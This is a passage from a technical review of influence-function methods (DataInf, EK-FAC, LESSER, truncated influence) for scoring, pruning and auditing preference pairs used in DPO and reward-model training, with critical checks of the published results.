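**Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix** assumes equal curvature in every direction. This adds no computation because the score is then plain gradient similarity. Damped methods also approach this result as $\lambda$ grows, because the $\lambda I$ term dominates $H + \lambda I$. A method that combines a sophisticated Hessian with heavy damping may therefore rank pairs almost the same way as plain gradient similarity.

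The conjugate gradient algorithm finds $s$ by minimizing the quadratic $\frac{1}{2} s^\top (H + \lambda I) s - u^\top s$. It never forms $H$, because each iteration needs only the product of $H$ with one vector. Backpropagating twice gives that product and takes at least as much compute as one ordinary gradient. The quadratic has a minimum only if $H + \lambda I$ has positive curvature in every direction. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias add damping of 0.01 to ensure this for their reward model, but the Hessian of a model that isn't fully trained can have curvature below −0.01, so the damping doesn't guarantee a minimum.

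Conjugate gradient also assumes that the matrix stays the same across iterations. Using the full pool each time keeps it fixed, but 50 iterations would then take at least as much computation as computing gradients over the whole pool 50 times. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias instead draw a new batch of 20 pairs at each iteration. This takes little computation, but it changes the matrix each time, so the usual guarantee of convergence no longer holds. Their algorithm also solves the system separately for each of 100 validation pairs and recomputes all the training gradients each time. They rank by the average of the 100 scores. Because the calculation is linear, one exact solution for the average validation gradient would give the same ranking.

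LiSSA, an older iterative method that Koh and Liang used, allows small batches, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that it often needs thousands of iterations.

**DataInf.** Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid iteration with two substitutions. They replace the Hessian of each layer with the average of $a_i a_i^\top$, where $a_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$. Then they average the inverses of the individual terms instead of inverting the average. Each inverse has a closed form, which gives, for each layer,

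$$\text{score}(d) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \left[ u^\top a_d - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(u^\top a_i)(a_i^\top a_d)}{\lambda + \lVert a_i \rVert^2} \right].$$

A pair's score is its gradient similarity, reduced to the extent that other training examples already push in the same useful direction. The compute required grows in proportion to the pool size and the number of trainable weights. Computing an exact inverse would take compute that grows with the cube of the number of weights in a layer.

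Averaging the inverses is exact if all the training gradients are identical, but it undercorrects when they differ. Suppose the pool has two gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 1. The true inverse multiplies the two coordinates by 0.33 and 0.67, so the second counts twice as much as the first. DataInf multiplies them by 0.60 and 0.75, so the second counts only 1.25 times as much. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA.

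The tests of DataInf used RoBERTa-large, a small language model, fine-tuned for classification with a fifth of the labels flipped. On a paraphrase task with rank-1 LoRA, DataInf scores correlated at 0.64 with the exact formula, compared with 0.50 for the identity matrix and 0.45 for LiSSA, which was unstable. The exact formula is the damped, layer-by-layer influence function, so the test did not involve retraining. On a larger task, 4,500 scores took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 with LiSSA and 11,279 with the exact formula.

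The first substitution requires the loss to be a negative log-likelihood, and DPO's loss qualifies because it is the negative log-probability of the preference label. But the identity behind the substitution holds only on average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and DataInf uses the recorded labels. For a DPO pair, this changes the curvature weight from $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$ to $(1 - \sigma(m))^2$. The two weights are equal when the margin $m$ is 0. At a margin of 4, the substitute is about 1/55 of the original weight, and at −2 it is about 7 times the original. DataInf will therefore overestimate the curvature along pairs that the model ranks against their labels, many of which may be mislabelled, and underestimate it along pairs the model has learned.

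DataInf uses only the dot products of gradients, so it works with compressed gradients. Min and colleagues combined DataInf with gradient compression for reward models and report a 2.5-fold speed-up over earlier methods. Once they had compressed the gradients, computing the scores took seconds.

**Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC)** replaces each layer's enormous curvature matrix with two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals at its output. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the input vector and the error vector. EK-FAC assumes that these two vectors are statistically independent and that different layers do not interact. It finds the main directions of each smaller matrix, then uses actual gradients to re-estimate the curvature along every combination of an input direction and an error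 direction. This corrects some of the error from assuming independence.

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute but is done only once per model, and each further validation gradient adds little. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, in tests that covered only the multilayer-perceptron weights of pretrained models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still applies EK-FAC to the same part of the network.

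EK-FAC suits LoRA less well. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $K$ outputs, it needs extra memory equal to $M/K + K/M + 1$ times the size of the weight matrix. This multiple is 3 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but 513 for the LoRA matrix that maps 4,096 inputs to 8 outputs. Kwon and colleagues also say that applying EK-FAC to LoRA models isn't straightforward. DPO requires a further change, because the published version estimates curvature by sampling next tokens from the model, whereas under DPO the random label is which of the two responses wins.

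These corrections all require computing a gradient for every pair in the pool. *ZOIF* (2026) avoids this by estimating influence from forward passes alone, and it saves more time by using only 2,000 random pool examples for the curvature step.

### Gradients from the output layer alone

*LESSER* keeps the LESS selection procedure but uses only the gradient of the output layer, the matrix $W$ that turns the model's last hidden state into word probabilities. For a loss that is a weighted sum over tokens, with weights $\alpha_t$, this gradient is

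$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (p_t - e_t) \, h_t^\top.$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector of predicted word probabilities, $e_t$ has a 1 for the actual word and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the last hidden state. A forward pass produces all three, so backpropagation through the model is unnecessary.

For SFT, extracting features from a pool of 197,196 examples takes an estimated 3.2 hours with LESSER and 56.2 hours with LESS, a 17.8-fold difference extrapolated from 10,000 examples. LESSER is faster partly because it uses one model instead of four checkpoints. It is still 4.4 times faster than LESS with a single checkpoint.

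The tests covered four models, five tasks and three budgets, with three training runs for each combination. The average absolute difference in benchmark score was 1.3 points between LESSER and LESS and 2.6 points between LESSER and random selection, but absolute differences don't show which method did better. When the signed differences from the full results are averaged, LESS leads LESSER by 0.2 points and LESSER leads random selection by 2.1. One combination inflates LESSER's lead over random selection. OLMo3-7B scored only 28.7 on grade-school mathematics with a random subset of 5,000 examples, although it scored 61.5 with 1,000 and 70.0 with 10,000. Without that case, the lead is 1.4 points. Most of it comes from the 1,000-example budget, where LESSER leads by 2.7 points, compared with about 0.7 at the two larger budgets. For Qwen3-4B, LESSER has no average lead over random selection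 across the three budgets.

LESSER and LESS chose mostly different examples. Of the 5,000 each chose, they shared between 143 and 1,004, compared with about 127 expected by chance. According to the paper, different examples can add up to similar training steps. To test this, the researchers compared the full gradients of whole batches. All batches share a common direction, which gives even random batches a median cosine of 0.81 with each other, so the researchers first subtracted the average random-batch gradient. The centred cosine was then 0.29 between LESSER and LESS batches, 0.03 for RDS+, an embedding method that compares hidden states, and 0.53 between two batches selected by LESS.

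This alignment does not predict benchmark scores well. At the same budget of 5,000 examples, RDS+ averaged about 0.4 points higher than LESSER and 0.2 higher than LESS, despite almost no alignment with LESS batches. LESSER is a good substitute for LESS in SFT and takes less compute, but these results are weaker evidence that gradients are the best thing to compare.

The experiments covered SFT, reinforcement learning and the choice of a teacher model for distillation, but not DPO. The formula also applies to DPO, with $\alpha_t = \beta(1 - \sigma(m))$ for tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha_t = -\beta(1 - \sigma(m))$ for tokens in the rejected one. The reinforcement-learning results may be the better guide to DPO, since both losses raise the probability of some responses to a prompt and lower that of others. In those experiments, the problems selected by LESSER and by full gradients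 in the first round overlapped by 69%, and the trained models reached the same final accuracy. But each method had only two training runs, and each problem's score combined 16 responses, which would average out some of the noise that remains in the score of a single preference pair.

### When scoring costs more than training

Selection reduces the compute needed for the final training run, but the developer has to score the whole pool first. The table gives the compute needed for scoring in epochs of training on the whole pool, calculated from the formulas and model dimensions in *LESSER* for LLaMA-2-7B.

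| Scoring method | Epochs of full fine-tuning | Epochs of LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, four checkpoints | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LESS, one checkpoint | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| LESSER | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Four-checkpoint scoring alone takes more compute than training all the weights on the whole pool for fewer than 3.2 epochs. The ratios should be similar for DPO, because the second response adds compute to both scoring and training. If the developer saves the reference model's outputs, computing them adds the equivalent of a third of an epoch of full fine-tuning to each. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reaches a similar result with simpler assumptions. It counts three checkpoints at the full 6 FLOPs per parameter, so scoring takes 1.5 times as much compute as the two epochs of training it assumes.

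The difference in running time is probably larger than the difference in FLOPs. LESSER needs 9.7 times fewer FLOPs than LESS but ran 17.8 times faster, which suggests that computing gradients one example at a time uses the hardware inefficiently.

The full comparison also includes the warm-up and the final run. Let $S$ be the cost of scoring and $w$ the cost of the warm-up, both in epochs on the whole pool. Let $f$ be the fraction of pairs kept and $E$ the number of epochs in the final run. Selection saves computing only if

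$$S + w < (1 - f) \, E.$$

For LESS with four checkpoints, $S$ is 3.2 and $w$ is about 0.14. If it keeps 5% of the pool, selection saves compute only when the final run lasts at least 3.6 epochs. For a single epoch of full fine-tuning, selecting and then training takes 3.4 times as much compute as training on everything. LESSER takes about 0.4 times as much under the same conditions.

Random selection is a harder comparison because it requires no compute for scoring. In *LESSER*, feature extraction accounts for 97% of the combined compute for extraction and training when LESS selects 10,000 SFT examples, and 99.7% when it selects 1,000. A developer could use the same compute to train on a much larger random subset. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, LESS uses about 190 times the FLOPs of an embedding method and five times those of a perplexity-based score, which needs only forward passes.

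Xia and colleagues argue that stored gradients can be reused for several targets. This gives LESS an advantage over methods that start again for each target, but not over training on the whole pool, because one model trained on everything also serves every target without further training. The case for LESS is stronger when training runs are repeated. A developer who tries four learning rates, at one epoch of full fine-tuning each, would use 4 epochs of compute with the whole pool and about 3.6 with LESS, including the scoring.

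Doing less backpropagation also reduces compute. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reuses old gradient features instead of recomputing all of them. Compute is proportional to the size of the scoring model, so a proxy model with an eighth of the parameters would reduce four-checkpoint LESS from 3.2 epochs to 0.4, though the pairs it selects must also suit the larger model.

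## Pruning and auditing reward-model data with influence functions

A developer who pays for influence scores needs to know whether retraining confirms them. Two 2025 studies tested influence scores on preference pairs, but both trained reward models rather than using DPO. A reward model learns from the same kind of pairs with nearly the same loss:

$$\ell_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

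The difference between the two rewards replaces the DPO margin, so the influence formula still applies, with reward gradients in place of log-probability gradients. However, results for reward models apply to DPO only by analogy. A reward model usually computes its score from the hidden state at the last token, whereas DPO adds up a log-probability for every token, so response length affects the two kinds of gradient differently. Researchers also evaluate a reward model without generating any text, by measuring its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

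### Pruning summary comparisons

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To save computation, they discarded the posts and dropped every pair in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens, which left about 8,500 pairs. Without the posts, their reward model, Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA, could learn which style of summary people prefer but could not check a summary against its source.

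They scored the pairs against 100 validation pairs, using conjugate gradient for the curvature correction. Then they removed the lowest-scoring pairs, retrained from the original checkpoint and measured accuracy on 1,000 other pairs. For comparison, they also removed pairs by gradient similarity and at random.

Removing 10% of the pairs by influence score gave the best result, raising accuracy 1.5 percentage points above training on all the pairs. That is 15 test pairs out of 1,000, and the paper acknowledges that the gain is not statistically significant. If accuracy is near 60% and the two measurements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.8 to +5.8 points. A paired test could be more sensitive because both models answer the same test pairs, but the gain would be significant only if the models' answers differed on fewer than about 6% of them. This was also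 the largest gain across several pruning rates, and selecting the largest tends to overstate the true effect. The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

Pairwise accuracy may be the wrong measure for this purpose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset after swapping a random share of the labels. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, so removing that many wrong labels would presumably gain about as little. By the same calculation as above, detecting a gain of 0.9 points would take about 23,000 test pairs. The average gap between the two rewards was more sensitive. It halved with 16% of the labels swapped in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% swapped in one with 2 billion. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest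 gaps left it mostly intact. A pruning method that finds only the obvious mistakes may therefore gain little.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias got a much clearer result when they removed the pairs ranked most helpful instead. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the top 30% by gradient similarity, but was about 56% when they removed the top 30% by influence score. This 6-point difference exceeds the margin of error of roughly 4 points, so gradient similarity contains information about which pairs the reward model needs. The top 30% might still make a poor training set. If the model mostly learned one feature from those pairs, such as a preferred length, removing them would eliminate that feature, but a model trained on them alone would learn little else.

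Gradient similarity may have had an advantage here because training was light. At a batch size of 124, three epochs come to about 200 steps, and the learning rate of 0.00001 is low for LoRA. When a model changes so little, its total change is roughly proportional to the sum of its training gradients, and the one-step expansion fits this case better than the influence function does.

The results for harmful pairs are harder to reconcile. According to the paper, the two methods agree strongly on which pairs are worst but only at about chance level on which are best. Yet removing the worst 10% by influence score beat the other methods, while removing the worst pairs by gradient similarity did about as well as removing random ones. Suppose the two lists of 850 pairs share 80% of their pairs. Each method then removes 170 pairs that the other keeps, and the two retraining sets of 7,650 pairs differ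 by about 2%. Those 170 pairs would have to be exceptionally harmful to produce a real difference in accuracy, so chance is the more likely explanation given the margin of error.

### The curvature explanation

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest another explanation, which they call speculation. Helpful pairs may lie in flat parts of the loss surface, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix and both scores work well, while harmful pairs may lie on steep slopes, where the curvature correction is needed to measure how surprising an error is.

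The reported rankings contradict this explanation. The two methods agreed about the worst pairs and disagreed about the best, but they would do the reverse if the inverse Hessian were close to the identity for helpful pairs. The explanation also treats curvature as a property of each pair, but the influence formula uses one Hessian for the whole training set. It therefore applies the same correction to two pairs with exactly opposite gradients, even though one is helpful and the other harmful.

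Curvature seems to matter in general. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and compared predicted effects with about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. More accurate approximations of the Hessian gave more accurate influence scores, although the differences shrank near convergence. They did not test plain gradient similarity or separate harmful examples from helpful ones, so their results don't support the proposed asymmetry. Noise from the changing batches in Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's solver could explain the disagreement about the best pairs, but not why the worst pairs were unaffected.

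There is also evidence that curvature correction isn't necessary for finding harmful examples. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test in which 20% of the images in a digit dataset had wrong labels. The researchers ranked the images by self-influence, which is an image's estimated effect on its own loss and requires no validation set. TracIn, which has no curvature correction, did slightly better than influence functions.

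Gradient similarity may also miss harmful examples because their gradients are short. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that mislabelled images can have gradients that oppose those of clean images but are shorter, which makes them hard to detect with a dot product. A preference pair that the model ranks against its label has a weight above 0.5, so its gradient would be short only if its difference vector were short.

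### Validation sets that expose a labelling bias

Min and colleagues used influence scores to look for labels that reflect a particular bias. A shared bias pushes a model consistently in one direction, whereas random labelling errors partly cancel out. For example, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives, under idealized assumptions, that whether training makes a model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user) depends on the annotators' average bias towards agreement. Models trained with DPO also learned label bias in *BA-DPO* (2026), across every model and setting tested.

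Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and biased some of the labels in two experiments. In one, they made the longer response the chosen one in a fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In the other, they had two language models rate responses for sycophancy and reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each biased dataset.

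Each bias has its own validation set for finding the reversed labels. The Concise set has 2,629 held-out pairs in which the chosen response is the shorter one, and the Less Sycophantic set has 171 in which it is the less sycophantic one. In an ordinary validation set, length partly cancels out of the average difference vector because the longer response wins some pairs and loses others. It doesn't cancel in the Concise set, so the validation direction points towards answers that are both better and shorter. A pair whose label rewards length tends to point the other way and get a negative score.

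The compression method that Min and colleagues used is called one-permutation, one-random-projection (OPORP). After shuffling a gradient's entries, it replaces each bin $b$ of about 640 entries with their sum, using random signs $\rho_i$:

$$\tilde g_b = \sum_{i \in b} \rho_i \, g_i$$

When two gradients $g$ and $h$ go through the same shuffle and signs, the dot product of the results contains every wanted term $g_i h_i$, because $\rho_i^2 = 1$. It also contains cross terms $\rho_i \rho_j g_i h_j$, which average to zero. The method processes each entry once, whereas a dense projection processes the whole gradient once for every output number.

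The compressed gradients for 100,000 pairs took up 24.4 GB and took 11.1 hours to produce. Without compression, DataInf needed 28.8 hours, because storing the gradients was impractical and it had to backpropagate more than once.

The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen reversed pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unreversed one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

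| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Compression changed the influence results by less than 0.01. At the same false-positive rate, influence scores detected more of the biased labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length bias and 14.8 for sycophancy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might well close the gap on length bias.

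Even with these AUC values, a human checker would still have a lot of work. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the influence detector has to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only 14% of the flagged pairs are reversed. For sycophancy, it has to flag about 7,800 pairs, of which 6% are reversed.

The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, response length, which can be read directly from the data. Every label reversed for length now favours the longer response. If the untouched pairs have the same mix of lengths as the altered fifth, flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer would give an AUC of about 0.64, better than every detector in the table except influence. By the same arithmetic, influence scores must have an AUC of at least 0.72 among the pairs that favour the longer response, so they detect more than length.

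Influence scores probably add information about how strongly the reward model's ranking contradicts a label. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with a Verbose set, in which the longer response wins, the AUC fell to 0.202. The reversed pairs looked unusually helpful, even compared with other pairs that favour the longer response. Large gradients would explain both results. A reversed pair that the model still ranks against its label has a high weight, so it gets an extreme score, and the direction of the validation gradient determines whether that score is positive or negative.

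The validation set can be small, since about 50 pairs were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy. Its source matters more than its size, since the AUC for length was only 0.620 with 145 concise pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2.

### Checking and correcting the labels

Min and colleagues also looked for errors in the original human labels. Four annotators, two of whom had worked on the paper, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. They disagreed with 47 of the suspicious labels and 13 of the random ones for length, and with 55 and 33 for sycophancy. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because people often differ on these pairs. In Wu's experiment, participants agreed with the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. But the differences between the suspicious and random pairs are too large to be chance.

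The flagged pairs still need a human check. The annotators agreed with 38 of the 100 labels flagged for length, so reversing all 100 automatically would fix 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong.

On the artificially biased data, Min and colleagues reversed labels automatically and retrained the reward models. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. The target set is Concise or Less Sycophantic, the opposite set contains the remaining held-out pairs with the reverse tendency, and the last column is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by set size.

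| Training labels | Target set | Opposite set | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Same, with 9.84% reversed by influence | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| Original, before length bias | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| Sycophancy-biased | 55.6 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Same, with 6.26% reversed by influence | 71.9 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Original, before sycophancy bias | 62.6 | 74.0 | 67.9 |

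The large gains on the target sets are partly circular, because the same pairs determined which labels to reverse. For length, the combined accuracy is below chance (50%) in every row, even with the original labels, so these reward models are a poor basis for judging any correction. For sycophancy, the combined gain is 19 pairs out of 321, which is within the margin of error.

The losses on the opposite sets show the risk of using narrow validation sets. The longer answer is sometimes better, but a Concise set contains no such cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing the data by length lowers overall preference accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

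Min and colleagues also used influence scores to improve a labeller's strategy. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who both judged responses by a weighted sum of four HelpSteer2 ratings (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) but used different weights. Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs, and Alice labelled a validation set of about 430. After training a reward model on Bob's labels, the researchers split his pairs into a more helpful half and a more harmful half by their influence on Alice's pairs. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two halves by their ratings, and replaced Bob's weights with the classifier's.

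Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points from about 73%, while two distance-based methods lowered it. This task is easier than judging individual pairs because the classifier estimates only four weights from thousands of scores, so much of the noise averages out. A human labeller couldn't adopt new weights so precisely, and two people would also disagree about the ratings themselves. Despite this large improvement in the labels, reward-model accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, much as one would expect from Wu's results.

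### Wrong labels and the best subset

Koh and Liang originally proposed using influence scores to decide which labels a person should check first. In their test on spam emails, checking the examples with the highest self-influence first repaired the dataset faster than starting with those with the highest loss. The scores only have to rank enough mistakes near the top, because the person catches the false alarms. How well they do this depends on the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) used them to find over 90% of the wrong labels among handwritten digits, but the scores separated wrong from correct labels much less clearly on chest X-rays.

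Choosing a training subset requires an accurate ranking of the good pairs as well. A pair about cooking may have no effect on a mathematics target, whether or not it is labelled correctly. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for $k$-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that, in a simpler kind of model, the scores that were best at detecting wrong labels found many that hardly affected accuracy, while a different score was better at finding the examples whose correction helped. The rankings from Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest a similar problem for preference pairs, since two methods that agree about the worst pairs can disagree almost completely about the best.

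The best way to handle a suspicious pair is also uncertain. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, none based on influence, by training Llama3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data. Removing suspicious pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. One method flags a pair when most of six reward models score the rejected response above the chosen one. On a safety dataset, removing the flagged pairs raised the trained model's average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing their labels lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li also read a sample of flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague prompts and two poor responses, which relabeling could not fix.

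The main comparison has no random-removal baseline, so part of the gain could come from training on fewer pairs. There were also no verified labels to show how many of the flagged pairs were wrong.

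## Retraining with DPO on pairs ranked by influence

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment missing from the reward-model studies. They computed influence scores for the DPO loss itself, using gradient similarity with no curvature correction. They then chose pairs by these scores and retrained language models with DPO on those pairs. They concluded that the highest-scoring pairs are not the best ones to train on.

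### The low, middle and high thirds

This conclusion comes from a small preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues randomly drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They ran SFT on chat data for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, then trained each with DPO on the 5,000 training pairs for five epochs. At each epoch's checkpoint, they scored all the training pairs, sorted them into equal thirds by influence, and continued DPO from that checkpoint on each third separately. The table shows the results on the 300 test pairs.

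| Third used for further training | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Low influence | rises | falls below zero |
| Middle influence | falls steadily | rises |
| High influence | falls, then rises | keeps rising |

The result for the low third matches the theory's prediction. Training loss fell, so the models learned these pairs, and learning them made the models worse at ordering other pairs. This is good evidence that influence scores can find harmful pairs under DPO.

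The high third is stranger, because a larger margin always means a lower loss for any single pair, but the average margin and average loss can still rise together. Suppose ten test pairs all have a margin of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.474. If two of them rise to 8 and the other eight fall to −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.2 and the average loss rises to 0.779. Zhang and colleagues believe that the models similarly overfitted to a narrow group of pairs, whose margins were soon too large to reduce the loss any further, while the margins of most other pairs shrank.

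A simpler explanation also fits the curves. High-influence pairs all push the parameters in roughly the direction that lowers validation loss, so their steps add up and the model moves a long way. Suppose a model has a margin of 1 on 70% of the test pairs and −1 on the rest, and further training multiplies every margin by four. The average margin rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and the average loss doubles from 0.61 to 1.22, although the model still orders the same pairs correctly. If this explanation is right, the remedy would be fewer steps or a lower learning rate rather than different pairs. The early fall in test loss is consistent with it, since influence scores predict only the effect of small changes to the model. Counting the correctly ordered test pairs would help separate the two explanations.

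Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to subjective validation labels. That explains little here, because the test and validation pairs come from the same dataset and both are based on GPT-4's ratings. A gradient averaged over 3,000 pairs should represent 300 others from the same source fairly well.

Their remedy is the truncated influence function (TIF), which keeps a pair only if its influence score lies between two thresholds:

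$$\text{TIF}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta_{\text{small}} < \text{score}(d) < \delta_{\text{large}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The thresholds are percentiles of the scores in the pool. TIF is a filter and does not rank the pairs that it keeps.

### Two substitutes that need only forward passes

To avoid computing a gradient for every pair, Zhang and colleagues looked for forward-pass scores that correlate with influence. One is the loss difference, which they call LossDiff. It compares the current model, with parameters $\theta$, to an auxiliary model trained on the validation set, with parameters $\theta_{\text{val}}$:

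$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d)$$

A positive value means that training on the validation pairs also lowered the loss on pair $d$. The link to influence follows from a first-order expansion. If the auxiliary model is one small gradient step away from the current model, then $\theta_{\text{val}} - \theta = -\eta \nabla L_{\text{val}}$, and

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) \approx \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(d),$$

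which is the influence score times the learning rate. In practice the auxiliary model trains on the validation set for a whole stage, so the match is looser. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the loss difference had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with influence and a rank correlation of 0.80.

The other substitute is the pair's own margin under the current model, which requires no validation set. On the Llama model, its Pearson and rank correlations with influence were 0.67 and 0.66. A positive correlation is surprising at first, because the influence formula gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. It makes sense if the training and validation pairs come from the same source. Early DPO training then moves the parameters roughly along the validation direction $v$, so a pair's margin is roughly proportional to $v \cdot (g_w - g_l)$, and its influence is roughly proportional to

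$$m \, (1 - \sigma(m)).$$

This expression rises with the margin up to about 1.28 and then falls, so the margin should track influence well early in training and less well once the model has learned many of the pairs. This relationship also depends on the validation set resembling the pool. For a narrow target, such as mathematics, a large margin would be a poor predictor of influence.

The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both scores are in their middle ranges (IRM stands for implicit reward margin). A developer first trains the model briefly on the whole pool, for example for one epoch, and then trains the auxiliary model on the validation set. The developer then scores the pool with both models and retrains on the selected pairs for longer (two epochs in the main experiments).

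The paper gives the 10th and 90th percentiles as the thresholds for both scores in all models. Each score would then keep 80% of the pool, and both together would keep 64% if the scores were unrelated. The paper reports 64% for its three largest models, but 52% and 56% for two smaller ones. Two ranges that each cover 80% of the pool must overlap on at least 60% of it, so the smaller models must have had tighter thresholds.

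### How closely the selections agree

To check the substitutes, Zhang and colleagues compared the pairs they select with the pairs that exact TIF selects. They used the overlap coefficient, which is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

| Selected by | Qwen3-0.6B, epoch 1 | Qwen3-0.6B, epoch 2 | Llama-3.2-1B, epoch 1 | Llama-3.2-1B, epoch 2 |
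|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss difference | 0.695 | 0.664 | 0.669 | 0.658 |
| Margin | 0.688 | 0.647 | 0.697 | 0.603 |
| Both | 0.782 | 0.726 | 0.766 | 0.696 |

Large sets overlap a good deal by chance, which makes these figures look high. If two random sets keep shares $f_A$ and $f_B$ of the pool, their expected overlap coefficient is the larger of the two shares. For example, two random sets that each keep 60% have an overlap coefficient of about 0.60.

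The paper does not state what share of the pool each selection kept in these comparisons. However, all the reported overlaps for the combined rule are multiples of 1/3,000, to the four decimals given, so the smaller set probably held 3,000 of the 5,000 pairs. That puts the chance level at 0.60 or higher. At 0.60, the combined rule covers 24% to 45% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, and less if the chance level is higher. If exact TIF kept 60% of the pool, the margin's overlap of 0.603 at the second epoch is no better than chance.

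A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with such modest agreement because a middle band has two cut-offs, and pairs can cross either one when their scores change slightly, whereas a top-$K$ selection has only one. The overlap also fell from the first epoch to the second for every score and both models, which is consistent with the first-order approximations getting worse during training.

### The cost of selection

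On Llama-3.2-1B with one H100 GPU, computing exact influence took 9 hours 58 minutes and the combined rule took 4 minutes 59 seconds, a 120-fold difference. The exact calculation covered gradients for 3,000 validation pairs and 5,000 training pairs. The paper lists its speed on the training pairs as 4.35 pairs per second, but the run times show that the unit should be seconds per pair. As printed, the figures would make the Llama model three times as fast as the smaller Qwen model, but Qwen finished in a third of the time.

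The five-minute figure covers only the two forward passes. It leaves out the first epoch of DPO, which exact influence also needs, and the training of the auxiliary model, which exact influence does not need. If a training step takes three times as long as a forward pass, one epoch on the 3,000 validation pairs adds about four and a half minutes, and the combined rule would still be about 60 times faster than exact influence.

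Most of that advantage probably comes from the software. The exact calculation needs only about 1.3 times as many FLOPs as the combined rule with its auxiliary training, but this implementation of it was far slower than the gradient code timed in *LESSER*, even though *LESSER* used a larger model and an older GPU. A developer with efficient gradient code would therefore save much less time by using the combined rule than the paper's comparison suggests.

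Zhang and colleagues also considered computing influence from only some layers. They found that influence can be concentrated in certain layers or spread across all of them, and concluded that using a few layers would not be a reliable substitute for using them all. *LESSER* got good results for SFT from the output layer alone, so whether a few layers are enough may depend on the training objective or on how closely the approximate scores have to match the exact ones.

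For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 48,908 pairs took 2 hours 14 minutes. The whole procedure takes more compute than training on the full pool, so it is only worthwhile if it produces a better model. With LoRA, a forward pass takes about half as much compute as a training step, so the two scoring passes take about as much as one epoch of training. Adding the first epoch, a quarter of an epoch for the auxiliary model and 1.28 epochs for the final run gives about 3.5 epochs, compared with 2 for the full pool.

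### Retraining on 64% of the pairs

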